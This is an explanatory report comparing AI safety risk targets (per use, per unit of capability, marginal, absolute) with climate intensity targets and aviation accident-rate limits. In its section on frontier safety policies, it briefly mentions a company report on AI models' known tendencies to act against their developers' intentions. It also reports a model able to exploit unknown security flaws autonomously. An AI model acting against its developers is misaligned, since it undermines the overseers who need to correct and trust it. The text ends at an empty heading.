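# Risk per Unit of Capability and Absolute Risk as Targets for AI Safety

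## What a safety target can limit: rates, ratios and totals

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause some harm in ordinary use, and many researchers expect more capable systems to make larger harms possible. These harms range from a chatbot's bad medical advice to cyberattacks on power grids and biological weapons built with a model's help. A safety target is a stated limit on such harm. Developers adopt these targets in their own policies, and legislators write them into law. Regulators earlier set similar targets for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

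The quantity a safety target limits matters as much as the number it sets. A company can limit the average harm per use of its system, the harm relative to the system's capability, the harm the system adds to what would have happened anyway, or the total harm. While AI use and capability grow quickly, some of these quantities can fall as others rise, so a company may meet one target and miss another with the same product. Climate policy involves a similar choice between limiting carbon emissions per unit of economic output and capping total emissions.

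### The harm identity

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, over a stated period. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take this meaning from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. They prefer it for AI to the broader definition in ISO 31000, a general management standard that defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects.

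Exposure is the amount of activity that could cause harm. Depending on the system, the unit might be uses, users, models in service, or agent-hours (hours an AI system spends carrying out tasks on its own). Severity is how bad a harm is when it happens, measured in deaths, injuries or money. A rate is harm divided by exposure or by some other quantity, and the quantity it is divided by is called the denominator.

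A risk figure also needs a period and a list of the harms it covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from rocket launches. US regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new limit allows about the same overall risk as the old ones combined, even though the figure is more than three times as high.

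The quantities fit together in one identity:

expected harm = number of uses × probability of harm per use × average severity

"Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths counts as one expected death. The formula works for any unit of activity, as long as the probability refers to the same unit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply it to cybercrime in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from a success, then subtract the expected damage from the same route without AI. AI could raise any of the three factors. In their main calculations, it raises the number of attempts and, on some routes, the success rate, while damage per success stays fixed.

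They also multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. Access through a public interface counts as 1, access for vetted customers as less than 1, and publication of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which anyone could then copy and modify) possibly as more than 1. On this account, a developer can raise expected harm by giving more people access to a model, even if the model becomes no more capable.

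The identity resembles the Kaya identity of climate economics, which expresses carbon dioxide emissions as the product of population, income per person, energy used per unit of income and carbon emitted per unit of energy. In both identities, the total can rise while one factor falls if the other factors grow enough to outweigh the fall.

### Four kinds of target

A target for risk per use limits expected harm divided by the number of uses. The number of uses cancels, leaving probability times severity, so the target does not limit how much people use the system.

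A target for risk per unit of capability limits expected harm divided by some measure of what the system can do, such as a test score. Capability does not appear in the identity, but it can raise or lower the factors that do. A more capable system may make fewer mistakes, attract more users, and do more damage when something goes wrong.

A target for marginal risk limits how much expected harm with the system can exceed expected harm in a chosen baseline, such as a world without AI or one with only rivals' models. An absolute target limits total harm, regardless of how much the system is used, what benefits it brings or what others do. Whoever sets an absolute target has to decide whose total it covers, because a cap of 100 harms a week for each company allows 1,000 a week from ten companies.

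A company can meet a target for its rate of harm and still miss one for total harm. Suppose a service has a billion uses a week and causes one serious harm per ten million uses, or 100 harms a week. The company sets every target so as to do no worse than this. Assume also that the harms are equally severe throughout and that no other service causes harm of this kind. A year later, the company has halved the rate to one harm per twenty million uses, but use has grown fivefold, so the service causes 250 harms a week.

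| Target | At the start | A year later | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per use | 1 harm per 10 million uses | 1 harm per 20 million uses | Yes |
| Risk per unit of capability, if capability tripled | 100 harms per point | 83 harms per point | Yes |
| Risk per unit of capability, if capability doubled | 100 harms per point | 125 harms per point | No |
| Marginal risk, if users would otherwise turn to a rival with the old rate | 0 added | 250 fewer than with the rival | Yes |
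| Marginal risk, if users would otherwise go without | 100 added | 250 added | No |
| Absolute risk | 100 a week | 250 a week | No |

The company can truthfully announce that its service is twice as safe, even though two and a half times as many people are injured. To hold the total at 100, the company would have had to cut the rate by 80 per cent, to one harm per fifty million uses. If use keeps growing at that pace for several years, the required cuts compound.

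The marginal result depends entirely on the baseline, while the capability result depends on the scale used to measure capability. The facts of the case don't determine which scale is right.

A target that limits risk per use may not limit risk per person. If five times as many people use the service, each as often as before, then each person's weekly risk has halved. If the same people use it five times as often, each person's weekly risk is 2.5 times what it was. The rate per use is the same in both cases. A simple count of incidents per use also wouldn't show a change in severity. If the average harm had become twice as bad, the 250 incidents would do as much harm as 500 of the old kind.

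### Why percentages mislead

Relative changes cause similar trouble when the starting levels differ. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Koessler and colleagues use this comparison to argue that, where AI worsens an existing danger, a limit on the increase should be set in deaths or dollars rather than per cent. To use invented numbers, a 5 per cent rise means 50,000 more deaths a year for a cause that kills a million people annually, but one more death every two years for a cause that kills ten.

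Cybercrime is closer to the heart attack example. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 5 per cent increase on the central figure is $25 billion. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation in 2024, and 5 per cent of that is $0.8 billion. The dollar value of a 5 per cent increase can therefore differ by a factor of about thirty, depending on which losses one counts.

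Limits stated as very small probabilities can also be ambiguous. A company that accepts "a 0.01 per cent increase" in the chance that terrorists obtain a biological weapon could mean percentage points or a proportional increase. If the chance was 1 per cent to begin with, an increase of 0.01 percentage points would raise it to 1.01 per cent. A proportional increase would raise it to 1.0001 per cent, which adds a hundredth as much risk.

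The word "absolute" has two uses here. An increase stated in absolute terms, such as 50 extra deaths a year, is still a marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total level of risk, including the deaths that would have happened without the system.

### Frontier safety policies and their thresholds

Most of AI companies' targets for severe harm appear in frontier safety policies, the rules that developers publish for managing severe risks from their most capable ("frontier") models. METR, a research group that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve policies that existed at the time. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a model's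 deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting its development.

Under a typical rule, if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such rules "if-then commitments."

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The kind of target has also changed. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had earlier committed to reducing its models' "absolute risk levels" to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot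 commit to following alone.

Three sorts of threshold appear in these policies and in law. They differ in what a developer or regulator has to measure.

A compute threshold is set on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a former US executive order required companies to report to the government above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anyone with access to the training records can count operations, and a developer can predict the count before training begins. But the count is only indirectly related to harm, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer study.

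A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two: "High" capability means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability means that it could open unprecedented ones. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still under development, and would slow that development until it had suitable safeguards. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

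A capability threshold sets no ratio, so it is not a target for risk per unit of capability, despite the similar name. It also leaves out how many attackers will obtain the model and how much damage they will do, both of which are needed to calculate expected harm. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the related criticism that rules of this type specify what developers should do as capability rises but contain little about who may obtain the capability afterwards.

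A risk threshold is a stated likelihood and severity of harm above which risk is unacceptable. It comes closest to what people care about, but estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that its practical use is disputed. It can take any of the four forms above, so someone who calls for "a risk threshold" has not yet said whether total risk may rise. For example, aviation regulators set theirs per flight-hour, so the permitted number of accidents grows with air traffic. A limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance of a major cyberattack is a marginal target.

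The published policies mix these types. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on the additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

Likelihood is the part most often missing. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, which also specifies severity but not likelihood. Anthropic's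 *Risk Report* (2026) gives likelihoods in words rather than numbers. It describes expected harm from known misalignment, meaning known tendencies of its models to act against their developers' intentions, as "low". Without a number, nobody outside the company can tell whether "low" this year means more or less expected harm than "low" last year.

### Frequent small harms and rare catastrophes

The identity can give the same expected total for many small harms and one improbable disaster. The service with 100 harms a week causes 5,200 a year. If each harm is a death, the expected number of deaths per year equals that of a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 5.2 million people. Few people would regulate the two the same way, and regulators in other industries generally do not. Many set one limit on an individual's risk of death and a separate one on the risk that a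 single event kills a group, as Koessler and colleagues describe.

When harms are frequent, their rate can be estimated by counting them. If a service causes about 250 a week, chance alone will typically move the weekly count by about 16, so a doubling of the rate would be obvious within days, provided that someone records the cases. A rate per use is then a meaningful measure of the product. The drawback of an absolute cap is also easy to see. With a limit of 100 harms a week and a rate of one per twenty million uses, the service in the example would have to turn people away after two billion uses a week, however much good the other three billion would do.

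The per-use rate has little meaning for catastrophes. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster each year and is used 52 billion times a year, the rate is one disaster per 52 trillion uses. If requests for recipes and homework help then raise total use fivefold, the rate falls to one per 260 trillion. The yearly chance of disaster stays the same, because the danger comes from a few malicious users or a single theft of the model.

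A company's past record is also weak evidence of whether it is meeting a target for rare events. If the yearly chance of disaster is one in a thousand, the chance of ten years without one is 99 per cent. If the yearly chance is ten times higher, the chance of ten years without one is still about 90 per cent. A company with a clean record could therefore be above or below its limit, and it cannot make up for an overshoot the following year as it could with small harms. Koessler and colleagues propose collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve the estimates. That should help with large disasters that start in the same way as small ones, as many accidents do, but much less with an attack or a loss of control unlike anything that came before.

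## Carbon intensity targets and emissions caps

Countries have tried limiting both the ratio and the total in climate policy, and economists have compared the results for more than twenty years. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, usually gross domestic product (GDP), while a cap limits the total tonnes emitted. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave most rich countries caps. Ratios are much more common elsewhere in environmental law, where regulators typically limit pollution per unit of fuel burned or per mile driven and let total pollution rise or fall with output.

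### The same target in two forms

Suppose a government expects a GDP of $1,000 billion in some future year, and emissions of 500 million tonnes if it does nothing. It wants to cut emissions to 400 million tonnes. It can either cap them at that level or limit them to 0.4 million tonnes per billion dollars of GDP. If GDP is $1,000 billion as expected, both rules permit the same emissions and cost the same.

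Ellerman and Sue Wing (2003), in *Absolute vs. Intensity-Based Emission Caps*, show that anyone who knows future GDP can turn any emissions cap into an intensity target by dividing by GDP, and turn it back by multiplying. The same works for a series of yearly limits. If GDP grows by 5 per cent a year, an intensity limit that falls by 4.8 per cent a year holds emissions level, and one that falls faster reduces them. A target's strictness therefore depends on the number chosen rather than on its form, so the common complaint that intensity targets are inherently weak is mistaken.

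The two forms permit different amounts of emissions when GDP differs from the forecast. If GDP reaches $1,100 billion, the intensity target permits 440 million tonnes and the cap still permits 400 million. If GDP reaches only $900 billion, the intensity target permits 360 million tonnes, which is stricter than the cap.

Ellerman and Sue Wing quantified this with a model of the world economy. They set an emissions limit for Germany in 2010, based on its share of the European Union's Kyoto commitment, and varied its average economic growth from 1995 onwards. In their results, the carbon price is the cost of cutting the last tonne of emissions.

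| Germany in 2010 | Growth of 3.7% a year | Growth of 2.4% (expected) | Growth of 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions under the cap, million tonnes of carbon | 215 | 215 | 215 |
| Emissions under the intensity target | 255 | 215 | 171 |
| Carbon price under the cap, per tonne | $324 | $148 | $0 |
| Carbon price under the intensity target | $173 | $148 | $122 |

Under a cap, unexpectedly fast or slow growth affects costs. Fast growth more than doubles the carbon price, while slow growth leaves the cap with no effect, because Germany's emissions fall below it anyway. Under an intensity target, unexpected growth mostly affects emissions, which end up 19 per cent above or 20 per cent below the expected level. Whether uncertainty about costs or emissions is worse depends on how steeply damage rises with emissions compared with the cost of cutting them, a comparison central to Martin Weitzman's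 1974 analysis of prices and quantities.

### When an intensity target makes the cut more predictable

Intensity targets don't always steady the burden on a country, although the German case suggests that they do. In *Absolute versus Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control*, Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song compare variances to work out the condition under which they do. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average, and its square root is the standard deviation.

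Let E be emissions without any policy and Y be GDP, both uncertain. Let C be the cap, and let γ be the equivalent intensity limit, which is C divided by expected GDP. The country has to cut E − C under the cap and E − γY under the intensity target. Since C is a fixed number, the variances are:

cap: var(E)

intensity target: var(E) + γ² var(Y) − 2γ cov(E, Y)

The second term is the noise that GDP brings into the target. The last term is the benefit, which comes from the target rising when emissions rise. The covariance, cov(E, Y), equals r × sd(E) × sd(Y), where sd is the standard deviation and r is the correlation between emissions and GDP. The intensity target gives the smaller variance when the benefit exceeds the noise:

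2γ × r × sd(E) × sd(Y) > γ² × sd(Y)²

Dividing both sides by 2γ × sd(E) × sd(Y) leaves r > γ × sd(Y) / (2 × sd(E)). Now let k be the cap divided by expected emissions, and let v be a standard deviation divided by its mean. Then γ equals k × expected emissions / expected GDP, and the condition becomes:

r > k × v(Y) / (2 × v(E))

An intensity target therefore helps when emissions follow GDP closely, when emissions are hard to forecast compared with GDP, or when the target is strict. A stricter target has a lower γ, which lets in less of the noise from GDP.

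In the example above, k is 400/500, or 0.8. Suppose the standard deviation is $50 billion for GDP, which is 5 per cent of its mean, and 30 million tonnes for emissions, which is 6 per cent. The intensity target then makes the required cut more predictable than the cap does only if the correlation exceeds 0.8 × 5 / (2 × 6), or about 0.33. The cut averages 100 million tonnes under either target, and its standard deviation under the cap is 30 million tonnes. The intensity target lowers that standard deviation to 24.1 million tonnes if the correlation is 0.6, but raises it to 32.6 million if the correlation is 0.2.

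### How closely emissions follow GDP

Sue Wing and colleagues tested the condition on data from 14 countries, each at three dates between 1980 and 1999. An intensity target was clearly better in 31 of the 42 cases and a cap in six. In the other five, the result depended on how strict the target was and on the degree of indexing. Intensity targets were most consistently better in developing countries. In rich countries, the link between emissions and GDP weakened or reversed during the years of high energy prices.

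Their second test weakens that result. They used successive US government forecasts for the year 2000 to measure how closely revisions to the emissions forecasts correlated with revisions to the GDP forecasts. Full indexing to GDP clearly beat a cap in only two of seven economies, western Europe and the former Soviet Union.

The second test is closer to the problem a government faces. Two series that both rise for decades will correlate strongly even if their unexpected changes are unrelated, and a government can plan for the rise. Marschinski and Edenhofer (2010), in *Revisiting the Case for Intensity Targets*, make this point and cite estimates for 19 high-emitting countries in which the correlation between unexpected changes ranges from 0.01 to 0.74. They suggest 0.5 as a rule of thumb for the threshold, which many countries would not reach.

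They also considered a historical case in which China, India and Russia had each promised in 2000 only to keep to the path that the US Energy Information Administration had forecast for 2010 in its 1999 outlook. Nobody would have expected these promises to require any cuts. Marschinski and Edenhofer compared that forecast with the agency's 2009 figures for 2010.

| | Emissions forecast | GDP forecast | Result under a cap | Result under an intensity target |
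|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29% too low | 30% too low | Cut of 2,122 million tonnes | Surplus of 62 million tonnes |
| India | 4% too high | 21% too low | Surplus of 49 million tonnes | Surplus of 433 million tonnes |
| Russia | 10% too low | 42% too low | Cut of 187 million tonnes | Surplus of 1,000 million tonnes |

The intensity target would have worked almost perfectly for China, because the two errors were nearly the same size. For India and Russia, it would have created large surpluses of permits, which climate negotiators call "hot air" because a country can sell them without having cut its emissions. Caps can also produce hot air, as Russia's Kyoto cap did.

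### Partly indexed targets

A government doesn't have to choose between no adjustment for GDP and full adjustment. Ellerman and Sue Wing propose a mixture:

permitted emissions = (1 − h) × cap + h × γ × GDP

Here h is the degree of indexing, which is 0 for a cap and 1 for a standard intensity target. Sue Wing and colleagues show that the variance of the cut is lowest when h equals r × v(E) / (k × v(Y)). In the worked example, this value is 0.9 if the correlation is 0.6, and 0.3 if it is 0.2. With h at 0.3, the weakly correlated country's cut has a standard deviation of 29.4 million tonnes, compared with 30 million under the cap and 32.6 million under full indexing.

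The gain is small because indexing can remove only the uncertainty that comes from GDP. At best it multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 − r²). Marschinski and Edenhofer point out that a correlation (r) of 0.5 allows a reduction of 13 per cent, and one of 0.75 allows 34 per cent.

More predictable costs could still matter a great deal if fear of high costs keeps countries from promising large cuts. Jotzo and Pezzey (2005), in *Optimal intensity targets for emissions trading under uncertainty*, modelled this by dividing the world into 18 countries and regions that agree on targets for 2020 and trade permits. The countries dislike the risk of a loss, so they accept stricter targets when costs are more predictable. Together they cut 6.5 billion tonnes a year under caps. The cut is 10 per cent larger under standard intensity targets and 17 per cent larger with the best degree of indexing for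 each country.

The best degree of indexing to GDP varies widely between countries. In the model, it equals the share of a country's emissions that moves with GDP, divided by the target as a share of expected emissions. The best figure for Japan is 1.34 because it burns a lot of fossil fuel and gets a strict target, so its limit should move by a larger percentage than its GDP. The figure for Indonesia is 0.19 because much of its emissions come from deforestation, which has little to do with whether GDP exceeds the forecast.

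The treaty's gain from indexing depends on two assumptions. Jotzo and Pezzey assume that countries dislike risk enough for uncertainty alone to lower the total cut under caps by a third, which leaves a lot for indexing to recover. They also assume that all energy emissions move with GDP. If only half do, standard intensity targets give cuts 15 per cent smaller than caps do, though the best degree of indexing still gives cuts 7 per cent larger. A government that indexes its target without a good estimate of the link between emissions and GDP can therefore do worse than with a plain cap.

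### Permit trading and the incentive to clean up

Marschinski and Edenhofer raise a separate problem about trade between countries with different kinds of target. A country with a cap that buys a permit for one tonne can emit one more tonne. A country with an intensity target can too, but the extra tonne also lets it produce more, and the higher GDP raises its allowance again. The permit is therefore worth more to that country, and it will outbid the other even if their economies and costs of cutting emissions are identical. Both gain financially from the trade, but their combined emissions rise. The effect reverses if the country with the intensity target is the seller. A tax on the traded permits would correct the distortion, if the countries agreed to it.

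Marschinski and Edenhofer also dispute the claim that intensity targets do more to encourage clean growth. In their model, a government can comply by making the whole economy less carbon-intensive, for instance with renewable energy, or by dealing with emissions afterwards, through capturing carbon from power stations or buying permits. Making the economy cleaner reduces both the level of emissions and how much they fluctuate. A cautious government gets the full benefit of smaller fluctuations under a cap, but less of it under an intensity target, because its emissions allowance still fluctuates with GDP however clean the economy is. In this model, the cap therefore gives the stronger incentive to make the economy cleaner. Marschinski and Edenhofer present the model as a simplified illustration, and other assumptions about technology could change the result.

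### The hidden subsidy to output

So far, this section has treated GDP as outside a government's control. But a company chooses its own output, so it can also meet an intensity target by producing more.

Take a company that makes q units of a product and emits e tonnes. It sells each unit at price p, and its costs, K(q, e), are lower if it can emit more. The rule is that emissions may be at most γ × output. To find the most profitable plan, economists add the rule to the profit with a weight, λ:

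p × q − K(q, e) + λ × (γ × q − e)

The weight λ is the extra profit the company would make if the rule allowed it one more tonne. At the best plan, a small change in either quantity makes no difference to this sum, which gives two conditions:

saving from emitting one more tonne = λ

cost of making one more unit = p + λγ

The first condition means that the company acts as if each tonne of emissions cost it λ. The second means that it acts as if it received an output subsidy of λγ per unit on top of the price, because making one more unit entitles it to emit γ more tonnes. Under a cap, the allowance doesn't depend on output, so the subsidy disappears and the charge on emissions remains.

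If λ is $50 a tonne and γ is 0.4 tonnes per unit, the bonus is $20 per unit. A product that emits 0.6 tonnes per unit is charged $30 and credited $20, for a net charge of $10. One that emits 0.3 tonnes is charged $15 and credited $20, for a net subsidy of $5, even though it pollutes. Under a cap with the same carbon price, the two products would be charged $30 and $15.

Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) prove that low-carbon fuel standards, which limit the average emissions per unit of energy in the fuels a company sells, can raise total emissions. For example, suppose fuel companies sell 100 units of a fuel that emits 100 kilograms per unit and 20 units of one that emits 60 kilograms. Total emissions are 11,200 kilograms and the average is about 93 per unit. To meet a new standard of 80, the companies must sell equal amounts of the two fuels. If they do this by selling more than 70 units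 of each, total emissions rise.

| Companies' response | Dirty fuel | Cleaner fuel | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standard | 100 units | 20 units | 11,200 kg |
| Replace dirty fuel, sell the same total | 60 units | 60 units | 9,600 kg |
| Mostly add cleaner fuel | 80 units | 80 units | 12,800 kg |

All the companies in the last row comply, and emissions are 14 per cent higher than before. Whether emissions rise depends on how strongly sales of each fuel respond to price. If companies can produce more of the cleaner fuel cheaply and drivers buy it readily, while sales of the dirty fuel barely change, the subsidy adds more emissions than the charge removes. Emissions can also rise if the standard is too lax.

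In practice, a carbon intensity standard for fuels seems unlikely to raise emissions. Holland and colleagues simulated a national standard for petrol and ethanol in the United States with a wide range of plausible values, and emissions fell. For one set of values, a 10 per cent cut in the carbon content of fuel lowered emissions by 45 per cent. The main drawback of the 10 per cent standard was its cost of between $307 and $2,272 per tonne avoided, compared with $60 to $868 for a cost-effective policy with the same reduction. The standard doesn't reward people for driving less, which is often the cheapest way to cut emissions.

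They argue that the same problem affects any rule that limits a rate when the total is what matters, and give examples from schools. In South Africa, the pass rate in the school-leaving examination rose after 1997, while the number of pupils who passed fell slightly. Researchers attributed this partly to schools' responses to political pressure over their pass rates. One remedy is to divide by a number the regulated party can no longer change. Holland and colleagues divide a company's current emissions by its *past* output, so extra production earns no extra allowance and the standard works like a cap.

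According to Sue Wing and colleagues, and to Jotzo and Pezzey, national intensity targets mostly avoid subsidizing output because no single company controls GDP. But a government can implement its national target by limiting each company's emissions per unit of output, which does subsidize output.

### What countries promised and what emissions did

Argentina made the first official offer of a target tied to GDP, at the UN climate conference of November 1999. Its formula made permitted emissions proportional to the square root of GDP, so if the economy was 10 per cent larger than expected, the limit would rise by about 5 per cent, much as with half indexing. This suited a country with many cattle, whose methane doesn't depend on the rest of the economy. Jotzo and Pezzey later calculated 0.60 as the best degree of indexing for Argentina. However, the Kyoto Protocol had no simple way for a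 developing country to take on a target, and the proposal never took effect, so it was never tested.

After rejecting the Kyoto Protocol, the United States set a voluntary goal in 2002 of cutting greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of GDP by 18 per cent in ten years. The government expected a fall of about 14 per cent without any new policy, and Sue Wing and colleagues report that analysts agreed the goal was indistinguishable from business as usual. The goal allowed emissions to rise if the economy grew by more than 22 per cent over the decade. Emissions in 2012 were in fact lower than in 2002, and the country beat its goal, but the goal itself contributed little. The financial crisis had held growth to about 20 per cent, and gas had replaced coal in many power stations.

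In 2009 China promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020, and it reported a cut of 48 per cent. Its economy more than tripled over the same period, so its emissions rose by roughly 70 per cent. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, China promised a cut of 60 to 65 per cent from the 2005 level by 2030, and it later raised this target to more than 65 per cent. A 65 per cent cut keeps emissions at or below their 2005 level only if the economy is no more than 2.9 times its 2005 size, and China's economy had passed that size before 2020.

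A country can halve its emissions per dollar of GDP, beat its own target, and still be the largest source of growth in the world's emissions, as China did. A cap might not have kept emissions lower, though. China had said it wouldn't accept a limit on its growth, and a cap loose enough for China to accept might have allowed emissions to rise just as much.

Giannousakis, Baumstark and Kriegler (2020), in *En route to China's mid-century climate goal*, compared an intensity target with an emissions cap for China in 2030. In their model, China also faces a strict cap in 2050, and investors don't know how fast the economy will grow. The cheapest route to the 2050 cap required emissions per unit of GDP to fall by 72 per cent by 2030, more than China had promised. A 2030 cap prepared the economy for 2050 better than the equivalent intensity target did, on several criteria. The intensity target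 protected China against unexpectedly fast growth but raised the cost of climate policy when growth was slow.

In September 2025 China announced its first target for an absolute reduction in emissions, which is to bring net greenhouse gas emissions across the economy 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. Its carbon dioxide emissions had been roughly level since early 2024. China didn't specify the height of the peak, so the target doesn't set a fixed limit in tonnes, and a higher peak would make it easier to meet. If emissions peak at 14 billion tonnes, a 10 per cent cut leaves 12.6 billion; if they peak at 15 billion, it leaves 13.5 billion.

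India has continued to set intensity targets. In 2015 it promised to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 33 to 35 per cent between 2005 and 2030, and in 2022 it raised the target to 45 per cent. It reported a 36 per cent cut by 2020, meeting its original target ten years early, while its economy more than doubled and its total emissions kept growing. A 45 per cent cut allows total emissions to rise if the economy grows more than 1.8-fold over the 25 years, and India's had grown by more than that well before 2020. The target was meant to allow this rise because India's emissions per person are low.

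### Google's energy per prompt and its total energy

AI companies' energy use shows the same divergence over a much shorter time. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google executives, reports that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 7.91 watt-hours in May 2024 and 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, a 33-fold reduction. It also reports that carbon emissions per prompt fell 44-fold.

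Google's total electricity use rose, however. Its data centres used 27 per cent more in 2024, according to the same paper. S&P Global (2026) reports that their consumption rose by another 38.4 per cent in 2025 to 42 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours), more than double the 2022 figure. New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* puts the data centres' increase that year at 11.8 terawatt-hours.

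The two sets of figures measure different activities. Data centres also run search, video and other companies' software, and they train new models, none of which counts as a text prompt. A billion median Gemini prompts a day would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.2 per cent of the data centres' electricity. A median also doesn't reflect how much energy the heaviest uses consume. If a tenth of requests turned into hour-long tasks for AI agents, total energy use could multiply while the median stayed the same. Google still cited the May 2025 comparison in mid-2026, noting that the figure may change as models and users' behaviour change.

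Total emissions also depend on the accounting method. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* covers the 2025 figures of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's purchased energy caused 15.1 million tonnes of emissions based on the average mix of the grids it draws on, or 2.8 million after credit for the clean power it buys under contract. S&P Global reports that, by the second method, Google's operational emissions fell by 2 per cent in 2025 despite the surge in electricity use.

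The growth came from the supply chain, which includes making chips and building data centres. Google counts 11.6 million tonnes of supply-chain emissions towards its climate goals, 25 per cent more than in 2024, according to New Project Media. Alphabet's full figure is 15.9 million tonnes. Google's count is lower because it leaves out some purchases of food, goods and services, as ESG Dive explains.

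The total emissions that Google counts rose by 18 per cent in 2025, to a record high, while its electricity use rose by 37 per cent, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) attributes the industry's rising emissions to growing use, which has more than offset the savings per prompt. Google's emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by about 14 per cent, enough to meet a target of, say, a 10 per cent cut. With electricity use growing by 37 per cent, they would have had to fall by 27 per cent to keep total emissions flat.

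## Accident rates in aviation, nuclear power and road traffic

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors also limit harm per unit of activity, and governments have long measured road safety in deaths per mile. Air and road traffic grew for decades while these measures were in use, and planners once expected nuclear power to do the same. In each field, someone eventually had to ask how total harm was changing.

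### One catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours

Koessler and colleagues report that, under US aviation rules, any failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion for each hour the aircraft flies.

Regulators derived this figure from past accident rates. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the rate for system faults equally among them, which allowed each failure about one occurrence per billion hours.

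A rate suits aircraft certification because a manufacturer has to show that a design is safe before it knows how many aircraft it will sell. But if every design only just met the standard, system faults would cause one crash in a year with 10 million flight-hours and eight in a year with 80 million. The limit for each type of catastrophic failure has stayed at one in a billion per flight-hour since the 1980s, while air traffic has grown several-fold.

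Bo Lundberg, who directed Sweden's aeronautical research institute, argued in *Speed and Safety in Civil Aviation* (1962) that the total number of accidents mattered more than the rate. He accepted that flying was already safe enough for the individual passenger. But about 800 passengers a year were dying on scheduled flights, and he thought the number of accidents was damaging public confidence. He warned that if traffic kept growing and the rate stayed the same, the number would become disastrous for the industry.

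Lundberg assumed that the public would tolerate about 400 deaths a year. To hold deaths at that level, the rate has to fall in proportion to traffic:

permitted rate = 400 deaths / passenger-miles flown in the year

At the time, the rate was 11 deaths per billion passenger-miles. The table compares the goals he proposed with the rates that would have held deaths at 400.

| Year | Expected traffic, billion passenger-miles | Deaths per billion miles that would hold the total at 400 | Lundberg's goal, deaths per billion miles | Total deaths if the industry met the goal |
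|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 450 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 450 |
| 1995 | 1,200 | 0.33 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 480 to 720 |
| 2010 | 2,500 | 0.16 | 0.25 to 0.4 | 625 to 1,000 |

He thought the constant total was unattainable in practice, so he didn't propose it as a formal goal. Safety depended largely on designs and rules that were 10 to 15 years old, so he suggested setting a new, stricter rate about every 15 years. Under his goals, deaths would still rise slowly, and he left open whether that was acceptable. He calculated that about 500,000 people would die between 1965 and 2010 if safety didn't improve, compared with 35,000 if the industry met the goals. Between 700 and 800 people died on scheduled flights in 2010, which was within his range for that year, although traffic was somewhat higher than he had expected.

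Lundberg also noticed that risk comparisons depend heavily on the denominator. His 1980 goal would have made flying somewhat safer than trains and buses per mile, but about four times as dangerous per hour, because aircraft cover more miles in an hour. Many accidents happen during take-off and landing, so a shift towards short flights could raise the number of accidents faster than the number of miles.

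### The 1997 commission and the five-fold cut

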